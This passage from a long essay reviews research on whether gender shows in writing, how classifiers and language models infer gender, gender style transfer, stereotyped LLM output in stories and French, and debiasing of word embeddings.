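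The researchers conclude that an analysis that starts by dividing people into women and men becomes a "house of mirrors", which can only produce evidence for the division it assumed. This is partly right, since a study with two labels can't reveal a third gender. But such a study can still show that the two groups write alike, and some have.

The clustering doesn't fully avoid the problem either. The program didn't use gender to form the clusters, but the researchers described them using binary labels based on first names. They acknowledge that these labels will be wrong for some people, so they draw conclusions only about overall trends.

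### Comparing women and men within a genre

*Gender and genre variation in weblogs* (Herring and Paolillo, 2006) separated the effects of genre and gender using diary blogs, which are about the blogger's own life, and filter blogs, which are about outside events. Earlier research had found that women wrote more of the diary blogs and men wrote almost all of the filter blogs.

Herring and Paolillo chose 127 entries from 44 blogs, with roughly equal numbers of diary and filter entries by women and by men. Where they could, they took both kinds of entry from the same blog. They then counted features that Koppel, Argamon and colleagues had associated with women, such as pronouns, or with men, such as "the" and numbers. Diary entries contained more of the "female" features, and filter entries contained more of the "male" ones, whoever had written them. Within each genre, women and men did not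 differ significantly in their use of these features.

This result weighs against treating a high rate of pronouns as a sign of a female author. But a study of 44 bloggers can easily miss a moderate difference, and genre doesn't seem to explain everything, since Koppel and colleagues found that women used more pronouns than men in both fiction and non-fiction. Fullwood (2013), in *Sex, blogs, and baring your soul*, found more self-disclosure in diary blogs than in filter blogs, but also that men were more likely to swear and to attack other people.

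Audience and topic also affect how people write. Herring had earlier described a "list effect" in academic email discussions, where people of any gender tended to use "female" features on majority-female lists and "male" features on majority-male lists. People choose which lists to join, so this could partly reflect who joins. Herring and Paolillo also cite an experiment in which Janssen and Murachver asked undergraduates to write about emotional subjects or political debates. Topic had the greatest influence on their language. The emotional passages had more features associated with women, and the political ones had more associated with men.

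Larson studied a genre with much stricter rules, the legal memorandum. In his dissertation, *Gender/Genre*, he examined how students' existing writing habits, which their gender may have influenced, interact with the conventions of a profession they are trying to enter. In a 2016 article, he compared 193 memoranda by first-year law students in the United States, using the categories Gender F and Gender M, which he created for the study. He used a scale developed by the linguist Douglas Biber that runs from "involved" texts, with many first-person pronouns and contractions, to "informational" texts, with more prepositions and longer words. Earlier researchers had associated the involved end with women, but Larson found no difference between the two groups.

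The title of Georgia Tech's press release about the article, *Actually, Men and Women Don’t Communicate Differently, at Least In Writing* (2016), greatly overstates the finding. Larson tested one scale in one genre, and his students had good reason to think their careers might depend on following the genre's conventions. This narrower result is enough for his practical aim. He hoped that questioning beliefs about gender differences would keep those beliefs from reducing people's confidence in female lawyers.

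A defender of stable gender differences could say that the rules of legal writing merely hide them. Critics who follow Butler would reply that every kind of writing has norms, even a chat with friends, so no setting shows how people write without them. Both accounts fit the memoranda. To choose between them, a researcher would have to change the norms and see whether the differences changed too.

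### Guessing gender from Dutch tweets

*Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard* (Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues, 2014) used an online game to study whether a person's writing also misleads human readers, which a classifier's errors don't show. Players read between 20 and 40 tweets by one of 200 Dutch Twitter users and guessed the user's sex and age. The researchers replaced names in the tweets with similar ones and removed links. After discarding implausible guesses and some repeat sessions, they had almost 42,000 guesses, or about 210 per user.

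For 32 of the 200 users (16%), most players guessed the wrong sex. The researchers' classifier was also wrong for 21 of those 32, or 10.5% of all users. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that between 10.5% and 16% of Dutch Twitter users don't write in the way the crowd associates with their sex. With only 200 users, the margin of error on the 16% figure is about five percentage points.

Two of the users illustrate different kinds of error. A 16-year-old boy wrote "lalaloveya <3", and 77% of players who saw his tweets thought he was female. He talked mostly with female friends, and the researchers suggest he may have adapted his style to them. A 40-year-old woman joked about falling over and the fall of the Dutch government, and only 46% of players guessed she was a woman. The boy's tweets contained strong signals of the wrong gender, while the woman's contained few clear signals. More tweets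 might have helped players identify the woman, but more tweets like the boy's would probably have made them surer that he was a girl.

The players' guesses also formed a continuum. Nearly all players agreed about some users, opinion was evenly divided on others, and the results for women and men overlapped considerably. This shows that tweets vary in how strongly they suggest a gender to readers, but not that the users' own genders lie on a continuum, since a woman can be sure of her gender and tweet only about topics that don't indicate it, such as train delays.

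Nguyen and colleagues call their reference label "biological sex", but annotators assigned it after looking at users' tweets and their profiles on Twitter and other sites, so it is perceived gender based on more evidence than the players had. The researchers also acknowledge that they studied differences between people and not variation within one person's writing, so they did not check how the boy wrote to his male friends.

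### What language models can infer

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, tested how well three language models guess gender, using posts by 1,000 Twitter users who had stated their gender in a survey. The posts averaged 92 characters. From a single post, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 69% of the time when it gave an answer, compared with 54% for always guessing "female". GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to guess for most posts.

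More text doesn't remove the errors. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) used ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They kept only the users' messages and removed those in which a model detected an explicit statement of gender or other personal characteristics. They then asked the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B to infer each person's gender. It correctly identified 89% of the men but only half of the women. Overall, it was right for about 76% of users, compared with the 66% it would have got right by always answering "male".

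The model's explanations suggest why it did worse on women. It often took questions about Linux, software engineering or finance as signs that the writer was a man, and it classified 165 of the 360 women as men. A woman who asks for help with her code may be writing exactly as her female colleagues do, but the model treats the topic as evidence about her gender. A model's explanations don't always reflect how it reached its answer, but the errors are consistent with these explanations.

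Zaman and Garimella also ran the test on growing portions of each history. For half of the people whose gender the model eventually got right and kept right, the first 5% of their messages was enough. Each larger portion included all the earlier messages, so this result doesn't establish that gender is stable in writing. The model could have kept the same answer because of the early messages, even if the later ones alone would have suggested a different gender.

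Neither Claude Sonnet 4.5 nor Llama-3.3-70B is among the strongest models available in late 2026, so newer ones may well score higher. Several other studies help to explain what such scores measure:

- **Setting.** Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, trained simple classifiers on Reddit comments. Gender was easier to predict than personality, but accuracy for personal attributes varied from one Reddit community to another.
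- **Content.** Pagan and colleagues also asked the models to recommend posts without telling them who had written them. Claude favoured posts by men, but this preference fell by more than half when the researchers controlled for topic, length, tone and similar features. The remaining preference could reflect gendered style or content that they had not measured.
- **Similarity between authors.** *Unfair Mistakes on Social Media* (2025) examines programs that try to work out which person wrote a text. When a program chose the wrong author for a woman's text, it was more likely to choose another woman than a man. Women's texts therefore had something in common, though this could have been subject matter as well as style.
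- **Rewriting.** In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), researchers had language models rewrite people's texts, after which classifiers labelled the authors "male" more often. The effect was small, but an author's gender doesn't change when a chatbot corrects their grammar.

Models can also mistake a formal tone for a trait of the writer. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten exam answers and asked them to match each one to a 17-year-old boy, a 28-year-old woman or a 45-year-old man. The boy had written formally, and three of the models most often attributed his answer to the woman, but Claude Fable 5 identified him in 33 of 36 attempts. Reminding the models that writers adapt to their audience improved the results of two but had no detectable effect on the three weakest. The experiment used only three texts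 and varied age as well as gender, so it can't show how common this mistake is.

### What a higher score would show

If a future model inferred people's stated gender from their ordinary messages with 99% accuracy, this would show that the messages contained almost everything needed to recover the label. Removing names would then do little to hide the writers' gender, and it would be wrong to claim that women and men write alike in those settings.

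Even if a classifier could predict writers' gender very accurately, the correlation between gender and language would not show whether people were expressing a gender they already had or producing one by following norms. Norms can create the differences that a classifier detects, as they did when complaints from colleagues led the women in Maria's office to end their emails with "Thanks!". Very high accuracy is therefore compatible with the performative view.

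A model might score highly at predicting gender without relying on gendered style. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the author of a text without searching the web or choosing from a list. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous machine-learning paper reviews that had never been public. It also identified the usernames behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. If a model identifies the woman who wrote a review, it may predict her gender from information it already has about her rather than from her prose.

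Researchers can reduce this problem by testing people whose writing the model is unlikely to have seen. Desai and colleagues found that asking a model how well it knows a person works as a check. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly attributed fewer than 2% of texts by people it said it did not know at all. Their results also show that a personal style can be recognisable without being gendered. A model might identify a woman by her unusual use of semicolons, even if other women don't share that habit.

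### A study that could settle the question about writing

The evidence against one male and one female style is strong, because it comes from both word counts and human readers, and the exceptions are too numerous to dismiss. The evidence on stability is much thinner. None of these studies followed the same people across several audiences and over many years, and nearly all of them used two gender labels. A better study would do the following:

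1. Recruit several thousand people who have published little online, including enough trans and nonbinary people to analyse separately. Ask them every year to describe their gender in their own words.
2. Have each person write about the same kind of event, such as a cancelled train, to a friend, an employer and a group of strangers. Choose at random whether the strangers are mostly women or mostly men.
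3. Decide at random whether the readers will know who wrote each message, and tell the writer in advance.
4. Repeat the tasks for ten years, using new events but the same audiences.

Differences in interests would matter much less because everyone would write about the same events in the same genres. Random assignment would also remove the problem that people choose their own friends and discussion groups. The researchers could then calculate *D*ₛ for each setting. On a 100-point scale, gaps between women and men of 10 points with friends, 9 with employers and 10 in anonymous messages would be good evidence that writing reveals something stable, if the same features still produced them ten years later. Gaps of 12, 1 and 4 points, produced by different features by the end of the study, would support the view that gendered writing follows norms.

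Comparing named and anonymous messages would test whether people write in gendered ways to avoid disapproval. Existing evidence gives this idea little support, since Fullwood found that it made only a limited difference whether readers could identify a blogger. But people may follow norms out of habit even when nobody can hold them to account, so a gender gap that persisted in anonymous messages would not rule out norms as the cause.

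Some participants would probably come out as trans during the ten years, and their messages could be especially informative. If a trans woman's writing already resembled other women's before she told anyone, being treated as a woman could not have caused the resemblance. If her writing changed only after friends and colleagues began to treat her as a woman, their expectations would be a more likely cause, although she might also have decided to write differently. The researchers would need many such participants, because one person's writing can change for other reasons, such as a new job.

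Even clear results wouldn't settle the dispute about the nature of gender. If the gap never changed, Butler could say that people had learned the norms in childhood and kept repeating them. If it disappeared in some settings, Serano could accept that, because her account doesn't depend on how people write. But the study would test Conclusion A, that a fixed label misdescribes how language and gender relate, which is the conclusion that matters most to someone building a gender classifier.

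## Do gender labels make generated text more stereotyped?

Critics who blame gender labels for stereotyped text have to show that a system produces more of it with a label than without one. Their best examples come from gender style transfer, in which a program rewrites a text to sound as if someone of another gender wrote it. The systems described here date from 2016 to 2020, before chat models could do this from a one-line request.

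### Rewriting a review to match a label

A style-transfer program needs a large collection of labelled text. In 2016, Reddy and Knight supplied a widely used one, made up of Yelp reviews of food businesses. They sorted the reviews into "male" and "female" by the reviewers' usernames, according to *Fair Transfer of Multiple Style Attributes in Text* (Dabas, Madaan and colleagues, 2020).

Reddy and Knight's program replaced individual words. According to *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger, 2021), it chose words and their substitutes by measuring how strongly a word was associated with a gender label, how close a possible substitute was in meaning and grammar, and how well the substitute fit the sentence. For example, it might replace "bro" with "love".

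Later programs rewrote whole sentences. Prabhumoye, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2018), in *Style Transfer Through Back-Translation*, translated each sentence into another language, because translation tends to wash out an author's style. A "male" or "female" generator then produced a new English version. Sudhakar, Upadhyay and Maheswaran (2019), in *Transforming Delete, Retrieve, Generate Approach for Controlled Text Style Transfer*, kept the original sentence but removed the words that seemed to reveal its label. Their most successful version worked as follows:

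1. The researchers train a classifier on the labelled reviews.
2. The program deletes the words that the classifier relies on most, and treats the rest as the sentence's content.
3. A language model learns to rebuild complete sentences from the remaining words and the original label. To change the style, the researchers give it the opposite label.
4. The model writes five candidates, and the program keeps the one that the classifier rates as most typical of the new label.
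5. A second classifier, trained on the same labelled reviews, judges whether the rewrite has succeeded.

One published example begins "this is a spot that's making very solid food" and has the label "male". The "female" version begins "this is a cute spot that's making me very happy". Both end by praising the quality of the product. The rewrite was supposed to change only the style, but it replaced the opening judgement about the food with a feeling, so the "female" version doesn't express the opinion of a woman who thinks the restaurant serves solid food.

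An example with invented numbers shows how the scoring favours such rewrites. Suppose that "cute" appears in 3% of reviews labelled "female" and 1% of those labelled "male", and that "happy" appears in 6% and 3%. If a classifier starts from even odds and treats the two words as independent evidence, it gives a review containing "cute" a 75% probability of being "female" (odds of 3 to 1). Adding "happy" raises this to 86% (6 to 1). A program that always keeps the highest-scoring candidate will use "cute" much more often than women do, since 97% of the reviews labelled "female" don't contain the word.

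The final score has a similar fault. The second classifier gave the expected label to 82% of real sentences. The other 18% include sentences by women that it didn't label as women's writing, and a rewrite that resembled one of these would count as a failure. The score therefore measures how closely a rewrite matches the patterns the classifier associates with women, which cover only part of how women write.

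Sudhakar and colleagues asked human raters only about fluency and preserved content, not about gender, which they thought was too hard for the raters to judge. The raters preferred this system to the back-translation system for content in 70% of comparisons, so the "cute spot" came from the system that better preserved meaning. Even by the classifier's standard, only 57.9% of the system's rewrites succeeded. The researchers also acknowledged that a program could get a high style score by ignoring the original and printing a random sentence from the target set.

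Training on gender labels also brought in writing habits that have little to do with gender. Dabas and colleagues found that 88.1% of the sentences in the Yelp training data were informal, and warned that a system trained to change gender would also make text more informal. They proposed a system that controlled gender and formality together, partly because a chatbot talking to an elderly woman might need to sound formal, polite and "female". This reason assumes that a woman wants a chatbot to write as women supposedly do.

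Researchers came to describe gender labels inferred from usernames as facts about biological sex. Sudhakar and colleagues said that the two genders in the data corresponded to "markers of sex", and *Revision in Continuous Space* (2019) described the same reviews as "annotated with two sexes". In *PGST* (2020), Khan Mohammadi and Mirroshandel swapped adjectives and adverbs in English and Persian texts, arguing that men's and women's language has "deeply rooted" differences. They measured success by how often their own gender classifier misclassified the result. Troiano and colleagues say in their survey that the field treats gender as a biological fact. Their survey groups gender with the styles that authors express unintentionally, which is close to the view that writing reveals a fixed gender.

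One good use for this technology is helping people hide their gender from classifiers, as Reddy and Knight wanted to do, and it makes sense to measure success at that with a classifier. But a woman who wants privacy doesn't need to sound like a stereotypical man, because text that leaves the classifier unsure is enough.

### Asking a chat model to sound masculine or feminine

A user can put a gender label in a chat model's prompt. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023), an early study of such prompts, examined descriptions of imaginary people that language models wrote for different groups. The words that distinguished descriptions of women included "grace", "delicate" and "petite". For descriptions of nonbinary people, the distinguishing words included "gender", "identity" and "norms", so the label had made gender itself a main topic.

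*A Cracked Mirror* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026) tested how such labels affect conversation in a much larger experiment. In October 2026, the researchers recruited 1,060 US adults, who each had five three-minute chats with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. Before each chat, the researchers randomly chose one of seven levels from "very masculine" to "very feminine" and told the model to let that level shape its tone and wording, without giving examples of what the levels meant. Like *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, the study drew on Butler and treated gender as something that language performs.

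After each chat, participants rated their partner on the same seven levels, which the researchers scored from 0 to 6. The average ratings for the 5,264 usable chats were as follows:

| Style the model was told to use | Score for that style | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Very masculine | 0 | 1.76 |
| Moderately masculine | 1 | 1.98 |
| Slightly masculine | 2 | 2.27 |
| Neither masculine nor feminine | 3 | 2.73 |
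| Slightly feminine | 4 | 3.52 |
| Moderately feminine | 5 | 3.88 |
| Very feminine | 6 | 4.27 |

The label clearly changed how raters perceived the models. Ratings rose at every step, but the two extremes differed by an average of only 2.5 points out of a possible 6.

The average rating of 4.27 for chats with the "very feminine" prompt combines very different judgments. Many participants found these chats clearly feminine, while others found them neutral or even masculine. The median rating was 5, so at least half of the ratings were 5 or 6, and the lower half must have averaged about 3.5 or less to bring the average down to 4.27. The moderate average therefore does not show that the models avoided stereotypes. Also, because "very feminine" is the top of the scale, a participant who misjudges such a partner can only rate it too low.

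Participants had to explain each rating, and many mentioned stereotypes. Models with feminine prompts wrote longer replies, used "aww" and "oooh", and called people "sweetie" or "darling". Some participants found this warm, others annoying. Masculine prompts led to short, direct replies, which participants called logical or blunt. One participant compared a "very masculine" Mistral model to a "gym bro".

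The topic of a chat could outweigh the model's writing style in participants' judgments of gender. One participant rated a "very feminine" partner as slightly masculine because it showed knowledge of mixed martial arts, like the participant's husband or brother. At the masculine end of the scale, participants rated chats about sport as more masculine than chats about relationships. Some participants also doubted their own reasoning. One woman counted an interest in football as masculine, then added that she had watched a game herself the day before.

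The "neither" prompt received an average rating of 2.73, slightly on the masculine side of the midpoint. With 737 chats, the standard error was about 0.05, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Women gave this prompt somewhat more masculine ratings than men did, although the difference was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.047). The researchers suggest that people may perceive an apparently neutral style as masculine because they treat men's experience as the norm.

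Fadaei and colleagues warn that the "neither" prompt also tells the model how to perform gender, so it is not a no-prompt baseline. They didn't collect ratings of messages by real women and men, so a score of 4.27 can't show whether the models exaggerated femininity. The study was also limited to short chats in English with participants from one country. The researchers drew examples from transcripts and explanations but did not count how often cues such as "sweetie" appeared.

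### Animal stories with few female characters

Researchers can test whether a model produces stereotypes without a gender label by giving it a task that doesn't mention gender. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, asked six models to continue a story in which an animal says it must go somewhere, such as a river. They used seven animals and four destinations, and collected 23,800 stories. They used a program to find the pronouns that referred to the animal.

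The model called 2.2% of the animals "she" and 40.6% "he". The other stories used "it" or repeated the animal's name. The researchers compared these results with an earlier survey in which 1,327 readers of the online magazine *The Pudding* continued almost the same story. The last column of this table gives the percentage of animals that were female, leaving out the neutral stories.

| Writer | Neutral or name only | "He" | "She" | "She" among gendered animals |
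|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

Finkley and colleagues report that people were six times as likely as the models to write about a female animal. This slightly overstates the gap, because people wrote only stories set at a river, while the models also wrote stories in three other settings. In the models' river stories, 2.8% of the animals were female and 31.6% were male, so people were about five times as likely to choose "she". Compared with people, the models wrote about a fifth fewer male animals and almost four-fifths fewer female ones.

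The researchers suspect that companies have trained their models to avoid bias by avoiding gender, and that female characters have disappeared as a result. In UW News's *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh calls this a hypothesis, since outsiders can't see how companies train most of these models. The differences between models don't fit the hypothesis very well. OLMo 3 was the most neutral model, but it had the second-highest percentage of female animals, and its balance between "she" and "he" was close to the human one. GPT-5.1 and Gemini used neutral wording least, and more than 95% of the animals they gendered were male. Neutral wording may hide a preference for "he", but it doesn't seem to be the main reason female characters have disappeared.

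These results are a serious problem for the view that labels cause stereotyping. The prompts contained no gender label, yet the models produced only 8 female bears in 3,400 stories. The models probably learned the preference for "he" from human writing, where it is weaker.

### "Un athlète" and masculine forms in French

In French, a writer can favour men without describing anyone in particular. *Un athlète* can mean a male athlete or, as a masculine generic, an athlete of any gender, while *une athlète* is always female. In *Man Made Language Models?*, Doyen and Todirascu (2026) measured how often six models used masculine generics when answering general questions, such as requests for advice.

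The models received 10,000 prompts without masculine generics and 4,556 prompts with them. Masculine generics appeared in about 28% of replies to the first set and 79% of replies to the second. Much of this difference may come from the topics, because a prompt that mentions athletes will usually get an answer about athletes, while many answers to the first set don't mention people at all. A better comparison is the percentage of nouns for people that were masculine generics, which was 54% to 59% for the first set, depending on the model, and 77% to 80% for the second. The user's wording still seems to matter, although a model may simply be repeating a noun from the question.

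The models were no worse than people by this measure. In two collections of answers written by French speakers, masculine generics made up 61% and 65% of the nouns for people. When Doyen and Todirascu compared only replies that mentioned people, they found no clear difference between the models and the human writers. Models and humans both rarely used inclusive forms, such as *vendeur(euse)* for a salesperson of any gender.

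Models repeat this stereotype without strengthening it, but it can still affect readers. Doyen and Todirascu cite an experiment in which French and German speakers tended to imagine men when they read masculine plurals, even for jobs associated with women. Deleting every gender label from a company's user records would not stop its French chatbot from using masculine plurals such as *les étudiants*.

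### Less formal replies to "maybe we could"

A model can also treat people differently because of their wording, even without information about their gender. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) took 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters. They had GPT-4 rewrite each request twice, once adding features that earlier research had found more often in women's language, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "we" and "lovely", and once removing them. They then sent both versions to GPT-4 and three smaller models.

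The replies to the version associated with women were generally easier to read, with shorter words and a less formal style. The effect was clearest for emails and job applications, and much weaker for the 27 resignation letters. The abstract describes the replies as shorter too, but the word count differed significantly only for GPT-4's emails. Politeness and signs of confidence did not differ significantly. Dunham (2026) reports in *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* that the researchers also had an AI compare the replies, and that it usually judged the replies to the other version more authoritative and competent.

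The researchers then added an explicit gender cue by telling the model to sign the document with a common woman's or man's name. The names had almost no effect on any measure. This result counts against Van Koevering and Field's suggestion that the models may use wording as a proxy for gender. If a model wrote less formally because it inferred that the user was a woman, a woman's name should have had a similar effect. The models more likely respond directly to "maybe" and "we", whoever writes them. In that case, women would be worse off only to the extent that they use this wording more.

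Part of the difference may be reasonable. In one published pair, the first request begins "Compose an email" and the second begins "Let's compose an email together". The model answered the second by offering to help and suggesting a structure, which suits a request to work together.

The researchers tried to rule out simple imitation. The formality of an email request, for example, explained only 3.7% of the variation in the formality of the replies, and across all their measures of complexity, the prompt never explained more than about a third. But these figures describe variation among all the replies, much of which has nothing to do with the two versions, so imitation could explain a small part of the total variation and still explain most of the gap between the versions. The researchers also tested more directly whether the models had copied the added features into their replies, and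 found that this accounted for only part of the effect on a few measures.

The effect on real users is probably smaller than in the experiment. GPT-4 put several features into each request, but in a large collection of real prompts, only about 5% of sentences contained a hedge like "maybe" and fewer than 1% had a tag question like "isn't it?". Raters also found the rewritten prompts somewhat less realistic than real ones. All four models are old by late 2026, so current chatbots may respond differently.

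### A feedback loop in numbers

Critics who follow Butler also worry about what happens after people read generated text, because they think each repetition of a norm helps to maintain it. A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how a slight exaggeration could grow.

Suppose that 60% of the uses of "lovely" occur in texts labelled "female", so that *p* = 0.60. A text generator exaggerates this pattern according to the formula

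*s*(*p*) = *p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²).

For *p* = 0.60, this gives 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.692. If the system writes a fifth of all new text and people write the rest as before, the new share is

0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.692 = 0.618.

Now suppose people adopt the new pattern in their writing, and developers retrain the system on the new text. The system's share rises to 0.724, and the overall share becomes 0.8 × 0.618 + 0.2 × 0.724, or 0.640. After ten rounds, the overall share is about 0.86, so women now use the word far more often than men, when at first they used it only somewhat more often.

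The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that people copy what they read. The function *U* in the performative model represents this copying. If people kept using "lovely" as before and only the system changed, the overall share would level off at about 63%. For the share to grow, the system must also exaggerate the difference. A system that reproduced the 60% share accurately would change nothing, and one that used "lovely" more evenly would reduce the difference.

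Real systems seem to exaggerate some patterns and not others. In the animal stories set at a river, 75% of the animals that people gave a gender were male. In the models' stories the figure was 92%, close to the 90% that the formula gives. The match is a coincidence, but exaggeration of this size does occur. In French, by contrast, the models used masculine generics for a slightly smaller percentage of nouns for people than the human writers did.

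Nobody seems to have measured the whole loop for gender norms. Doyen and Todirascu describe three ways a model's bias could spread: people read generated text online, developers train new models on it, and users talk to chatbots directly. They didn't test whether any of these changes how people think or write. Finkley and colleagues leave the effect of the animal stories on readers to future research. Van Koevering and Field recommend following users over time to see whether they change their style to get better replies. If they do, the pressure would be the opposite of the one in the calculation, because women would have a reason to stop using "maybe" and "lovely".

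The nearest evidence is a 2017 French survey, cited by Doyen and Todirascu, in which people asked to name a celebrity named women more often when the question used inclusive or neutral wording. So wording can affect whom people think of a moment later, but norms last much longer, and people can resist them, as the woman who had watched football did when she questioned her own rating. To measure an effect on norms, researchers could randomly give some offices an email assistant that adapts its style to the user's gender label and others one that doesn't. A year later, they could compare how employees write without help and how they react to a blunt email from a woman.

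### What deleting the label would fix

Labels are responsible for the stereotypes in gender style transfer. Without the label "female", no classifier would have rewarded the program for replacing a mention of solid food with one of a cute spot. A label in a prompt can also cause harm, as when a model calls a user "sweetie" because its developer asked for a feminine assistant. The developer can avoid this by describing the behaviour they want, such as "friendly and brief", without mentioning gender.

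Deleting gender labels would not remove patterns that come from the text models learned from, from later training, or from the wording of the request. The bears in the animal stories would be no more likely to be female, the masculine forms in French would remain, and people who write "maybe" would still get less formal replies. A developer who removed gender from every user profile could easily believe the problem was gone, because they would no longer have labels for comparing groups.

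Gender labels make some of these harms easier to correct. The developer of a story app could tell the model to make half of its animals female, and Finkley and colleagues had to classify pronouns to discover the shortage of female animals. A label need not bring a stereotype if the instruction is specific enough, since "a female bear who repairs tractors" leaves less room for one than "a feminine bear". Other corrections don't require specifying anyone's gender. Doyen and Todirascu cite a German study in which a strict instruction to write gender-neutrally substantially increased the number of neutral and mixed forms.

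The evidence therefore supports Conclusion B, that a system which uses a fixed label helps to reproduce a norm, only for systems that aim at a gendered style. For ordinary text generation, the necessary comparison is still missing. Researchers would have to give the same model the same tasks with a "female" label, a "male" label and no label, and compare the results with what women and men write themselves.

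## Is the set of gender categories itself a source of harm?

A system can treat women and men equally and still fail people who don't fit its definition of either. If a hospital chatbot treats every nurse as a woman, its developers can try to weaken the link between women and nursing. But that would not help a trans man who has a cervix if he asks the chatbot about cervical screening and it tells him that men don't need any.

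One explanation of gender bias, which we can call the *association account*, is that "man" and "woman" are adequate categories that have acquired some bad associations. Another, the *category account*, is that the categories themselves cause harm, because there are only two of them and each is tied to one kind of body. Both can be true, but they lead to different solutions.

### Removing gender from word vectors

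The best-known technical version of the association account is in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016), which studied word embeddings. A *word embedding* represents each word as a vector (a list of numbers) calculated from the words that appear near it. Differences between vectors often correspond to relations between words. For example, "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen". In an embedding trained on Google News articles, "man" minus "woman" was also close to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker".

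The researchers imagined a search engine that used this embedding to rank students' web pages. If two pages differed only in the names John and Mary, a search for a computer science student would put John's page higher, because the embedding places computing terms closer to men's names.

Their remedy starts from pairs such as "she" and "he", which give a gender direction *g* in the embedding. If *w* is the vector for a word, *w* · *g* measures how much closer the word is to one end of that direction than to the other. For a word that ought to be neutral, the method subtracts this part,

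*w*′ = *w* − (*w* · *g*)*g*,

and rescales the result to length 1. In a toy embedding with two numbers per word, the first of them for gender, "nurse" might be (0.6, 0.8). Subtraction gives (0, 0.8) and rescaling gives (0, 1). A further step adjusts pairs like "she" and "he" so that "nurse" is equally close to both.

The method doesn't change words that are gendered by definition, such as "brother", so someone must decide which words qualify. The researchers listed "ovarian cancer" and "prostate cancer" as an appropriate she–he pair, alongside "queen" and "king". *Gender Trouble in Language Models* objects that this confuses bodies with pronouns and implies that nobody with a prostate can be "she".

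The objection slightly overstates what a vector can imply. Embeddings store degrees of similarity, so a link between "ovarian cancer" and "she" doesn't exclude men with the disease, and it could help a search engine because most patients are women. But most nurses are women too, and Bolukbasi and colleagues counted the link between "nurse" and "she" as bias, so frequency can't distinguish the two cases. They needed a standard for telling definitions from stereotypes, and for cancer they used the folk view of gender.

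A developer could reclassify "ovarian cancer" as neutral without changing the algorithm. The single gender direction is harder to fix. A score of zero means a word is equally close to "she" and "he", which is the right result for "table". If "nonbinary" also scores zero, the score can't distinguish a gender outside the pair from something with no gender.

### Calado on binary thinking

In *Some Myths About Bias*, Calado (2025) criticises such methods using queer studies, a field of the humanities that examines norms of gender and sexuality. Calado argues that NLP researchers treat even bias as a binary, either present or absent, and assume that making feminine and masculine words symmetrical will remove it.

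The Word-Embedding Association Test measures how closely an embedding links groups of people with other words, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones. Its score can show degrees of bias, but Calado is right that a single number can't show what kind of bias it is. In a study that Calado discusses, names that appeared less often in the training text got more negative scores. An auditor who saw only the score could mistake a shortage of text about a group for hostility towards it. Whether an association is harmful also depends on how it is used. "Delicate" might describe a woman's subtlety or support the idea that women need protection.

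The method of Bolukbasi and colleagues makes "babysit" equally close to "grandmother" and "grandfather", but making a word equally close to "spinster" and "bachelor" would not make "spinster" less insulting. Calado also cites a 2019 study by Gonen and Goldberg, which found that the method mostly hid bias. "Nurse" was no longer close to explicitly feminine words, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". This is strong evidence that the method did not fully remove bias, but weaker evidence for the category account, because stereotypes about any group could survive in the same way.

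Calado proposes multiplying gendered expressions instead of neutralising them, for example by adding phrases like "the pretty doctor" to training data. This might weaken the association between doctors and men, but it relies on the association between prettiness and women. Calado keeps the two gender categories and leaves nonbinary identities to future work, so the paper barely addresses whether a larger set of categories would be better.

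### An audit of 16 language models

*Gender Trouble in Language Models*, by Franziska Sofia Hafner, Ana Valdivia and Luc Rocher of the University of Oxford, tests the category account directly. They derived three requirements for a language model from Butler's work. The model should not equate gender with sex, should represent a range of genders meaningfully, and should not stereotype any of them.

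They tested 16 open models from five families (GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, Llama and Mistral), ranging from 60 million to 71 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They gave each model the start of a sentence, such as "The person who has testosterone is", and calculated the probability of each of seven endings: "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit" (a term used by some Indigenous North Americans). The prompts covered ten sex characteristics in matched pairs, such as testosterone and estrogen, or prostate and uterus.

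The researchers compared probabilities with a *log probability ratio*, log *P*(A) − log *P*(B), which is positive when A is more likely than B. If "a woman" has a probability of 2% after "estrogen" and 0.5% after "testosterone", the ratio is log 4, or about 1.4. They used three versions:

| Ratio | What it compares | Meaning of a positive score |
|---|---|---|
| Folk–subversive | "A man" with the other endings after "testosterone" | The ending that fits the folk view is more likely |
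| Sex–gender | "A woman" after "estrogen" with "a woman" after "testosterone" | The female characteristic makes the ending more likely |
| Gender–illness | "Depression" after "nonbinary" with "depression" after "a man" | The gender term makes the illness more likely |

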